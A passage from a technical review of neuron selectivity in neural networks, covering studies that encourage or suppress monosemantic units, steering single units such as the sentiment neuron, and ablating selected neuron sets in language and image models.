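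Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic unit each, and five more had two. At low rates, many units responded to a large fraction of the features.

The monosemantic units all had moderately negative biases. This makes sense because squeezing 512 features into 64 numbers causes interference, and a negative bias keeps a unit at zero unless its own feature is present. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias at about −1. This silences every unit at first, and silent units can't learn, so they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until units began to fire, then stopped the shrinking for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate. Their loss and monosemanticity were comparable to those of the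 best network trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the activations to the loss.

Networks that started with negative biases did slightly better than networks that didn't when they had more than 512 units, and slightly worse when they had 256, 384 or 512. With 128 or fewer units, there was no visible difference. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that networks develop polysemantic units when they have too few units for their features. Monosemantic units also depended on features being rare. They started to disappear when about 16 features were present at once, and almost none remained at about 128.

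Adding units is therefore one way to get selective units, but it takes more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but the loss rose significantly. Even their most selective networks had about 65 units that responded to most features. Together, those units passed on a rough copy of the input, which adjusted the network's confidence in its answers.

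### Inhibit or encourage?

Two groups have tried to settle whether monosemantic units help or hurt, and reached opposite conclusions.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic units. Part of their evidence came from language models of three sizes, where removing a unit that responded to French raised the loss on French text less in the larger models. Another possible explanation is that larger models have more units for French, so losing one matters less, however selective each unit is.

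To reduce monosemanticity during training, they needed a score that requires no labels. They took the squared distance of a unit's current activation *z* from its average *z̄*, divided by the variance *S*²:

φ = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²

For a unit that outputs 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest, φ is 99 when the unit is on and about 0.01 when it is off. The average of φ² over many inputs is the unit's kurtosis, before subtracting 3. Like kurtosis, φ therefore can't distinguish a unit that responds to French from one that fires at random just as rarely.

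In each training batch, Wang and colleagues found the unit with the highest φ and replaced its activation with its average, so that later layers had to get the information elsewhere. The replacement alone can make the unit more selective. Suppose a unit has an average of 1 and outputs 7 for cats. With 7 replaced by 1, a higher value would lower the loss, so training raises the unit's own output for cats to 8. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the update, which lowers the output from 7 to 6 instead.

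The gains were small. The average score of BERT, an early transformer for language, rose from 79.6 to 80.2 on a set of language-understanding tests, or to 80.5 after tuning. Two of the nine scores account for most of that rise. Three image classifiers gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points at best. A network that forecasts rain improved by about 4% on one measure of error with tuning and hardly at all without it.

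Lower selectivity may not have caused the gains. Wang and colleagues compared their method with the simple replacement that backfires. In a test of a single update on 10,000 units, the simple replacement made the units slightly more monosemantic. Yet it also raised BERT's average to 79.8, and one image classifier gained as much from it as from the untuned reversed version. Occasionally overwriting an extreme activation resembles dropout, which can help a network whether selectivity rises or falls.

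Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity*, dispute the premise. In GPT-2 models and a related model, they found no consistent relationship between model size and an existing indirect measure of monosemanticity, the size of a unit's incoming weights multiplied by its bias. They also argue that comparing different models is unreliable because the models differ in their data and training.

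Yan and colleagues then looked at how the indirect measure changes when a model is trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. In three GPT-2 models, DPO raised the measure in the earlier layers but lowered it in later ones. The Llama models they wanted to improve have no bias terms, so they switched to feature decorrelation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's activations for different inputs. It is high when different inputs produce very different patterns. They added a term to the DPO loss that rewards decorrelation and trained three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on small datasets.

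GPT-3.5, another language model, judged whether each response met the criteria. On a toxicity test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 44% to 56% for the base Llama 2 model and from 30% to 43% for its chat version. Llama 3 gained 3.8 points on average over three tests. On the sycophancy test, its share rose from 13.3% to 17.8%. Judging by these percentages, the test probably had 45 prompts, which would make the gain two responses.

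However, decorrelation doesn't measure how selective units are. Suppose a layer has two units, and their activations are (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Each unit responds to only one input, and the cosine similarity is 0. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Both units now respond to both inputs, but the similarity is still 0. Yan and colleagues show theoretically that features in perpendicular directions give decorrelated activations, but those directions needn't run along the units' axes.

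They offer two more signs that units became more selective. The variance across a layer's units rose in deeper layers, which they interpret as sparser activity, but variance also rises if every activation gets larger. They also list the tokens linked to the most prominent units after training with the new term. In the last layer these tokens form clear groups, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", but they give no such list for a model trained with plain DPO.

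Yan and colleagues' most direct method for making activity sparse was an L1 penalty on activations. It did better than plain DPO on all three tests for the base Llama 2 model and worse on all three for the chat version. If selectivity caused the gains, this penalty should have helped more reliably. They partly attribute the gains to less overfitting, since DPO tends to overfit small datasets.

The two studies therefore hardly contradict each other:

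| | Inhibiting | Encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| What the method changes | Rare, extreme activations of single units | Similarity of a whole layer's activations for different inputs |
| Networks | BERT, three image classifiers and a rain forecaster | Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Training | Mostly fine-tuning on labelled tasks | Preference training on small datasets |
| Measure of success | Test scores and forecast errors | GPT-3.5's verdicts on responses |

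One network could have both few extreme activations and a different activation pattern for each input. Both groups added a mild constraint during a short stage of training and saw modest improvements. As with the selectivity penalty that helped ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, many other constraints might have produced similar improvements.

### Few connections instead of rare firing

Spreading a feature over many units takes many connections, because each unit has to read the feature and pass it on. A team at OpenAI limited connections by training transformers in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this also made residual-stream activations sparser, although the team didn't directly train for that.

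The team mainly measured circuit size. For each of a set of simple tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest set of parts that could still do the task. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the team ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task dropped severely. The two tests show that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The circuits often include units that match a natural concept, with a few simple connections between them.

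The units in a small circuit aren't necessarily selective, because they may also belong to other circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead and found that many of the nonzero weights in these sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Making weights sparser lowers a model's capability. Larger models improve the trade-off, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. One of the OpenAI researchers wrote in a post that the models are extremely expensive to train and use, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models this way. The comparison with ordinary models is made at equal loss, without matching how expensive the models are to train and use.

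### Specialization that nobody asked for

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied when units become selective without being explicitly trained to. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 units on artificial data. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers indicated the cluster, and the cluster determined which of the next 25 numbers set the right answer. The network never saw the cluster labels.

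A unit counted as specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely towards the two numbers that matter for one cluster. For each specialized unit, Abedsoltan and colleagues then calculated the share of its activation energy, or mean squared activation, that came from that cluster:

*M* = energy in its own cluster / sum of its energies in all clusters

A unit that responds equally to all 25 clusters scores 0.04. A unit with an energy of 9 in its own cluster and 0.5 in each of the other 24 scores 9/21, or 0.43. A large total response to the other clusters lowers *M*, as it does the toy-model score.

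| Activation function | Specialized, among active units | Average *M* of specialized units | Specialized units with *M* above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 0.65 | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 0.44 | 46% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 0.95 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 0.67 | 72% |

ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated: they multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a switch. Random weights produced almost no specialized units. But specialized weights didn't guarantee a selective response, especially with GELU. The number that matters for one cluster also varies in inputs from the other 24, where it doesn't affect the answer, so a unit that reads it can respond to those inputs too unless something keeps the unit off. *M* covers only specialized units. Among all active units, about 10% with ReLU and 42% with ReGLU were both specialized and had an *M* above 0.5.

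Abedsoltan and colleagues also compared the networks with a method that learns one set of important directions for all the data. With one or two clusters, both did about equally well. With more clusters, the networks needed less data than the other method, because separate problems need separate features, which one shared set can't provide efficiently.

A mathematical proof supports this, but it applies to a network that fits the data as well as possible within a limit on its weights, not to one trained in the usual way. Their separate proof that units specialize covers only early training from very small weights. The comparison doesn't show whether a network would learn worse if its units couldn't specialize, because the rival method isn't a neural network. Leavitt and Morcos answered that question for classes by penalizing selectivity. Nobody appears to have applied such a penalty to these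 clustered problems, where it might do more harm.

### What else the designs change

Leavitt and Morcos found that even the smallest reward for class selectivity lowered an image classifier's accuracy. In toy models, Jermyn and colleagues obtained more single-feature units at the same or lower loss, provided there were enough units, which suggests that selectivity needn't hurt performance in general. Their units were selective for the features the task required, whereas the reward in the image classifiers pushed units in every layer to be selective for classes, even where edges or textures would have been more useful. The effect of selectivity on performance may therefore depend on the number of useful features per unit, which nobody can count in an ordinary image classifier or language model.

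The toy experiments are also the best controlled, because Jermyn and colleagues compared networks with the same design and task that differed only in how training started or proceeded. The language-model studies changed more at once. Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm along with SoLU, and a 16-layer model trained with the LayerNorm alone showed about half of the gain in interpretable units. In the weight-sparse models, the researchers controlled the number of connections, which altered the units' selectivity only indirectly.

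One way to separate the effects would be to train one language model with a penalty on rare, extreme activations of its units, and a second with the same penalty along randomly rotated axes of the same layers. The penalties would constrain the two models' activations similarly, but only the first model's penalty would apply to individual units. If the models performed equally well, the selectivity of single units probably wouldn't explain any gain or loss in performance.

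## Single selective units that change a model's output when set by hand

The experiments in the last two sections changed many units at once by altering how networks are designed or trained. In steering, researchers instead set one unit of a trained model to a chosen value and see how the output changes. The best-known example involves a unit in a model that writes product reviews.

### The sentiment neuron

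Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with a single layer of 4,096 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network in which each unit keeps a value in a memory cell and learned gates control when that value changes.

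To find out what the model had learned, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using the units' values at the end of each review. When they inspected the classifier, one unit stood out. Its values for IMDB film reviews formed two groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

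Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote new reviews. The model wrote lines like "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at 1 and "A waste of time and money." with it at −1. All the reviews they sampled at −1 contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. They suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

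The evidence for steering is a handful of printed samples for each setting. Radford and colleagues didn't fix any other unit in the same way, and they didn't count how many reviews were positive with and without fixing the unit. Since most of the training reviews were positive, the model would probably have written many positive reviews anyway, so the samples at −1 are more informative. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) still uses the method to give fake reviews a chosen sentiment.

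### Doing without the sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues found that the model's other units add little information about sentiment to what this one unit provides. That would also be true if the other units held the same information, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in this unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the unit from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on four sets of reviews.

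| Inputs to the classifier | Film sentences (SST) | Film sentences (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on three of the datasets and slightly raised it on the fourth. Most of 1,000 random sets of 100 units also beat the sentiment neuron on SST. Only about 2% of such sets would include the neuron, so the other units hold a lot of information about sentiment.

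When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the language model again, it also developed a sentiment neuron, but with the signs for positive and negative reversed.

They also showed that the units' final values may not represent the sentiment of the review. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The final values seem to depend heavily on the last words of the text, which fits Radford and colleagues' observation that the sentiment neuron's value follows the local sentiment as the model reads.

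*Selectivity considered harmful* calls the effect of ablating the sentiment neuron "equivocal" and groups Donnelly and Roegiest's study with others that rely on ablating single units. However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model intact. Their result shows that a new classifier can predict sentiment from other units, just as Lado and Dobs could decode information about faces from different sets of feature maps. Donnelly and Roegiest didn't generate any text, so their result doesn't show whether the language model uses the unit to do so.

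### Why steering and ablation can disagree

The steering result could still be right even if Donnelly and Roegiest had ablated the unit inside the language model and found no effect. Suppose a model has two identical units, A and B, that each output 10 after positive text and 0 after negative text. The model continues with praise if A + B is above a threshold and with a complaint otherwise. The table shows what happens with thresholds of 5 and 15.

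| Text so far | Change to A | A + B | Praise if the threshold is 5 | Praise if the threshold is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | None | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Positive | Set to 0 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Negative | None | 0 | No | No |
| Negative | Set to 10 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Negative | Set to 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 5, ablating A has no effect, as with the duplicate bed units earlier. But setting A to 10 after negative text turns a complaint into praise, because A alone is enough. Steering tests whether a unit can produce an effect, while ablation tests whether the effect depends on that unit. Steering can therefore reveal a unit's role even when a duplicate keeps ablation from detecting it.

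With a threshold of 15, the results are reversed. Ablating A stops the praise, but setting A to its normal maximum of 10 doesn't produce any. Setting it to 20 does, although the unit never reaches 20 by itself. Steering with exaggerated values can therefore make a unit look more powerful than it is in normal use. In the extreme case, a unit might be zero on all ordinary text but have a large outgoing weight. Setting it high would change the output, even though ablating it would have no effect on that text.

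An LSTM unit's output ranges from −1 to 1, so ablating the sentiment neuron to 0 puts it in the middle of its range. Fixing it at −1 adds evidence for negative sentiment, which could cancel out another unit at 1. The negative reviews generated this way therefore don't show that the model needs the unit to write positive ones. One way to test that would be to fix the unit at 0 after a positive opening and see whether the praise continues.

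### Trees and doors in generated images

Researchers have tested steering more thoroughly on image generators, where they can count the pixels that change. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network learns to tell these images from real ones. Training improves the generator until the second network has trouble doing so. The generator has no input image to recognise, so a unit that is active where a tree appears is part of the process that draws the tree.

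Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units responsible for particular objects in generators trained on scenes such as churches and conference rooms, in *GAN Dissection*. They first used Network Dissection to score how closely each unit's activation overlapped with objects in the generated images. They then searched for the set of units with the largest causal effect on an object, meaning the amount of the object in the image when the units are forced on minus the amount when they are forced to zero. Units forced on were set to their average activation where the object is present, a value within the generator's normal range.

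The two steps picked out different sets of units. Removing units chosen for their causal effect reduced trees more than removing the same number of units that best overlapped with trees. The units that match trees most closely are therefore not necessarily the ones that contribute most to drawing them.

Sets of units chosen by overlap still had a large effect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* removed 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a church generator, choosing those that best matched trees. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and parts that trees had hidden came into view, including walls and windows.

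Some objects were much harder to remove than others. Ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or fewer. *GAN Dissection* suggests that the generator must produce chairs because a conference room is defined by having them. Redundancy may also contribute, since far more than 20 units can match a single object. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas.

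Redundancy can also be seen without ablating any units. A threshold on one window unit in a kitchen generator predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether an image will have a large window. But the generator often produces large windows when this unit is inactive, so other units must be able to produce them too.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues could add a door to a church image by forcing 20 door units on at one position. The new door's size, style and angle suited the building. The same change to the units added a door most easily where there was already a window, and almost never in the sky or on a tree. When they traced the change through the later layers, they found that it had a larger effect on buildings than near trees or sky.

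The clearest control in this work comes from units that cause visible flaws. Bau, Zhu and colleagues inspected the images that activated each unit most strongly and marked 20 units whose images had obvious flaws. They then ablated either these units or 20 random ones, and scored the results with a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). Ablating the marked units lowered the score from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating the random ones gave 43.17. People preferred the images to the originals 72.4% of the time when the marked units were ablated, and 49.9% of the time when the random ones were. This shows that the improvement depended on which units were ablated.

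### Number units found by ablation

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated each unit of a language model in turn, then studied the units whose removal affected the model's performance. In the previous examples, researchers first found units that responded to something and then tested what those units did.

The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. It had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the verb agrees with "boy", not "cars". The model got a sentence right if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so chance accuracy is 50%. Each sentence type had 600 examples.

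Ablating either unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, had an exceptionally large effect on accuracy. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones.

| Kind of sentence | Intact | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100% | – | – |
| "The boys greet" | 100% | – | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
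| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |

A drop of 33 or 44 points on 600 sentences is far too large to be a chance result of searching 1,300 units. Lakretz and colleagues also found similar units in copies of the model trained from different random starting points.

A number unit affects the choice of verb form by storing whether the subject is singular or plural. Its input gate opens at the subject and mostly closes for nouns between the subject and the verb, while its forget gate keeps the stored value until the verb. The unit's outgoing weights then favour one verb form over the other. Another unit, 1150, follows the grammatical link between subject and verb and has strong connections to the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes this kind of unit as a signal for when to store and release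 the number.

Ablating a number unit does little harm on short sentences because other units carry the same information. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except the two number units. It worked well until the second noun, when its score fell to about zero, meaning it was almost always wrong. It was reading the number of the latest noun, which in these test sentences was always the opposite of the subject's.

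The same unit can therefore be redundant for one kind of input and essential for another. Testing only simple sentences would have missed both number units, and even a large set of natural sentences can miss one. On sentences taken from real text, ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect.

### Tense, number and gender in translation

Finding important units by ablation requires a task with measurable answers. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for a method that doesn't need one. They reasoned that units are probably important if similar ones develop in separately trained models. They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents, 15 to translate English into one of five languages and three to copy English text. For each unit in the layer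 that passes the input sentence to the half of the model that produces the output, they found the most similar units in the other models, then ranked the units by the strength of the match.

They tested the ranking by zeroing units at the top and bottom. Zeroing the top 10%, or 50 units, lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, by 15 to 20 points in an English–Spanish model. Zeroing the bottom 10% as a control lowered it by only 2 to 3 points, so the larger drop doesn't come just from losing 50 units.

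Bau, Belinkov and colleagues also ranked directions, which are weighted combinations of units, using a method based on the canonical correlation analysis that Leavitt and Morcos used. Removing the top five directions lowered the score by 15 points, about as much as removing 50 single units.

Many of the highly ranked units tracked a word's identity or its position in the sentence, and some tracked grammar. One unit in an English–Arabic model tended to be positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative for past-tense verbs, including irregular ones such as "held". It was far from perfectly selective, and responded weakly to nouns ending in "s", such as "videos". Similar units appeared in the other translation models, but the match was much weaker in the models that only copied English.

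Bau, Belinkov and colleagues then changed the activations of individual units to control the tense, number and gender of words in the translation, and report that this worked "to varying degrees of success". Together with the results on number units, this suggests that single units can have a strong influence when a property has only a few possible values and directly determines the form of a word. Sentiment also has two broad values, but a model can express it in many ways.

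### Shifting a probe and shifting the output

More recent work often steers directions instead of single units. For example, *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) steers features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The authors add or subtract twice the feature's highest activation in their data, a deliberately strong setting, like setting unit A to 20 in the example above.

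Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, work with individual neurons but change very many at once. They used 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. Their main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had to read a statement and name its trait. The experiment therefore tests how the model classifies statements about personality, not whether the model itself behaves like an extravert.

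They scored each MLP unit by how well its activation ranked one trait's statements above all others. To steer towards a trait, they set its most selective units to the 99th percentile of their activations for that trait's statements. They set the units selective for the original trait to the 1st percentile of their activations for other statements. These values are extreme for a unit but within its normal range.

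They then measured the effect on the trait name that the model generated and on the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the trait from the residual stream at layer 16.

| Change | Effect on the probe | Effect on the generated name |
|---|---|---|
| Units changed | Top 30% in layer 16 | Top 30% in the whole model |
| Switch to the target trait | Over 80% for some traits | Up to about 50% |
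| Switch to some other trait | Rare | Common for some traits, often to extraversion |

Raising the target trait's units was enough to move the probe towards that trait. Lowering the original trait's units without raising the target's mostly scattered the probe's answers over the other traits, as you would expect if lowering units removes evidence for one answer but adds none for any particular alternative.

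The units also affect the probe more directly than they affect the generated name. The probe computes weighted sums of the residual stream, which the MLP units change, so you would expect its answer to move if you changed thousands of units chosen because they separate the traits. The generated name depends on further processing, which can weaken the change, much as the GAN's later layers prevented a door from appearing in the sky.

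Harada and Hamada's study provides limited evidence about selectivity itself. They don't report the effect of changing an equally large random set of units, so some of the shift might come from disturbing 30% of the model. A set that large probably includes many units with only a slight preference for the trait. They also seem to have chosen the units using the same 60 statements they used to test the changes, so the effect on new statements could be smaller.

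The difference between the two tests is still informative because both used units chosen for the same kind of selectivity. When Harada and Hamada changed only the units in layer 16, where they had easily shifted the probe's output, the model almost never generated the target trait's name. Shifting a probe's output is therefore weak evidence that a set of units controls what a model writes.

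## Removing sets of selective neurons from large models

Studies that ablate a set of neurons usually compare the damage with that from ablating one or more control sets, including a random one. Harada and Hamada reported no random control set.

Researchers pick the neurons in one of two ways. Selection by response ranks neurons by how differently they respond to two kinds of input, such as French text and other text. Selection by attribution ranks them by an estimate of how much each neuron affects the model's output. Researchers calculate this estimate from gradients, without ablating any neurons.

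### Part-of-speech neurons in translation models

In an early study of this kind, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked the neurons of LSTM translation models in two ways. First, they trained a simple classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the model's activations, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. This is selection by response, because the weights depend only on the activations and the labels. Second, they ranked neurons by how closely each one matched a neuron in a separately trained model, as Bau, Belinkov and colleagues did.

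Ablating the 50 best-matched neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while ablating the 50 worst-matched lowered it by only 0.5. Ablating neurons in order of their part-of-speech weights did less damage than starting with the best-matched neurons, but more than starting with the worst-matched.

The part-of-speech neurons may still be important for grammar. BLEU scores the whole translation, and a neuron that affects only verb forms would change few words. Similarly, overall accuracy did not reveal the effect of AlexNet's bed unit.

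The weights are also an imperfect guide to which neurons hold the information. The classifier identified English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy using all neurons. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained it on only the top 10% of neurons, its accuracy was 89.1%, but it still reached 80.6% on the bottom 10%. Guessing each word's most common part of speech gives 91.6%, so the classifier may mostly have been recognising words.

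A more direct test is to measure how ablation affects the property used to select the neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) does this for neurons linked to parts of speech in the language model Llama-3. Ablating the verb neurons changed 46.3% of verb tags, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. Ablating the noun neurons changed 22.3% of noun tags, compared with 4.9% for random neurons.

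### The language network

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a "localizer", which compares brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and ranked units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences.

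A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after one of the model's blocks, so a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates has 131,072 units. Across ten models, ablating the most selective 0.125% of units, about 164 in a model of that size, caused a large drop in performance on three sets of language tests. The effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.8, compared with 0.1 for ablating the same number of randomly chosen units.

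When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated 1% of units, chosen for their selectivity, the models' output visibly degraded. For example, Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1% of units ablated, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

This is good evidence that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but weaker evidence that they are specialised for language, because a model that can only produce nonsense will also fail at arithmetic and most other tasks. The selected units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but that doesn't show whether other tasks also depend on them.

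The random sets were also a fairly weak control. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three per model from all the remaining units and didn't match them for layer or activity. Some residual-stream coordinates reach far larger values than others, as described in the section on kurtosis. If the language set contained more of the high-valued coordinates than the random sets did, ablating it would disturb the model more, regardless of what those coordinates respond to.

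### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

The same method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a specialised set of units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models, and one for reasoning about other people's thoughts, known as theory of mind, in only four.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Their theory-of-mind localizer compared 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs, and their reasoning localizer compared hard and easy arithmetic. They set the top 1% of units to zero and, as controls, did the same to 15 random sets and to the 1% of units with the lowest activations.

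Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the control units on any of the six tests. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. Removing the units found by the arithmetic localizer also harmed performance on theory-of-mind tests more than removing those found by the theory-of-mind localizer.

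These results are evidence against the localizer, but they don't show that the models lack specialised units. With only 20 stories and more than 100,000 units, many units will rank near the top by chance. Even if no unit had any real preference, the top 1% would have *t* values above about 2.5, which would look convincing for a single unit. The least active units may also be a poor control, because residual-stream coordinates can be negative and the lowest activations may be large negative values.

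### Why attribution can't test selectivity

In the first section's toy network, unit A responded only to beds, but the bedroom score depended only on unit B. A common attribution method, attribution patching, compares two versions of an input and multiplies two numbers for each neuron:

attribution = (activation for version 2 − activation for version 1) × gradient of the output

The gradient is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. In the toy network it equals the unit's weight.

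| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for a bedroom | 10 | 6 |
| Activation for a kitchen | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient of the bedroom score | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution | 0 | −2 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | About 0.4 |

Selection by response would pick A, and selection by attribution would pick B. Replacing B's bedroom activation with its kitchen activation lowers the bedroom score from 1 to −1, a drop equal to the attribution estimate of 2 points. This drop is expected, because the researcher chose B for its estimated effect.

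In a large model the estimate is only approximate, so ablation is a useful check on it. But a large drop in performance doesn't show that selective neurons are important, because the ablated neurons weren't chosen for their selectivity. Testing that requires choosing neurons by how selectively they respond, then checking whether the model depends on them.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to study six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, physical reasoning, and social reasoning. Each task has pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, replacing "the key" with "the keys" changes the correct verb from "is" to "are".

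For each task, they took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution. The sets for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain, and by 3.0% when they were in different domains. They then ablated the neurons for one task and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
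|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% between domains. The ablation gave each neuron the activation it would have for the other problem in the pair, which removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average activation.

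The table contains real findings even though Han and colleagues selected neurons by attribution, because they computed the attributions on one task and measured the damage on another. The method did not guarantee that neurons important for subject–verb agreement would also matter for other language tasks, or that they would hardly matter for arithmetic. The sets for other domains are a strong control, since Han and colleagues selected all the sets in the same way and the four domains' neurons were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. These controls rule out the possibility that every high-attribution neuron is important for everything.

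But a "language neuron" in this study only has to change its activity between "the key" and "the keys" in a way that affects the verb. It could also be active during arithmetic, with little effect on the answer. Han and colleagues would need to measure how narrowly their neurons respond to show that the neurons important for one domain are also selective for it.

Attribution found separate sets of neurons for reasoning and social tasks in all six models, while the localizers mostly failed to find them. That might mean a neuron's responses are a poor guide to what it does. However, Han and colleagues also used larger models, many more tasks and MLP neurons instead of residual-stream coordinates, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods on these abilities.

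### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

A fairer comparison exists for languages. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, on 44 sentences in Chinese and 44 in English. They used 32 sentences per language to rank neurons by activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, another form of attribution. They then set the top neurons to zero and measured how much the loss rose on the other 12 sentences, compared with zeroing a random set of equal size.

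Ablating the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. The effect was sometimes very large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average loss per token rose by 10.7 on one Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English sentence.

Ablating the English neurons gave different results. In 12 of the 17 models, Wu and colleagues couldn't distinguish the selective effect from zero, and in the other five it was significantly positive. One possible reason is that many neurons that matter for English also matter for Chinese. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ablating the English neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 4.2 more than it raised the loss on English.

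Wu and colleagues also add the two languages' effects together. The sum is significantly positive in all 17 models, which they take to mean that ablation hurts the targeted language more in every model. But a positive sum doesn't show this for each language, because a strong Chinese effect can outweigh an English effect in the wrong direction. In the same Llama model, the Chinese effect is 8.8 and the English effect is −4.2, so the sum is 4.6.

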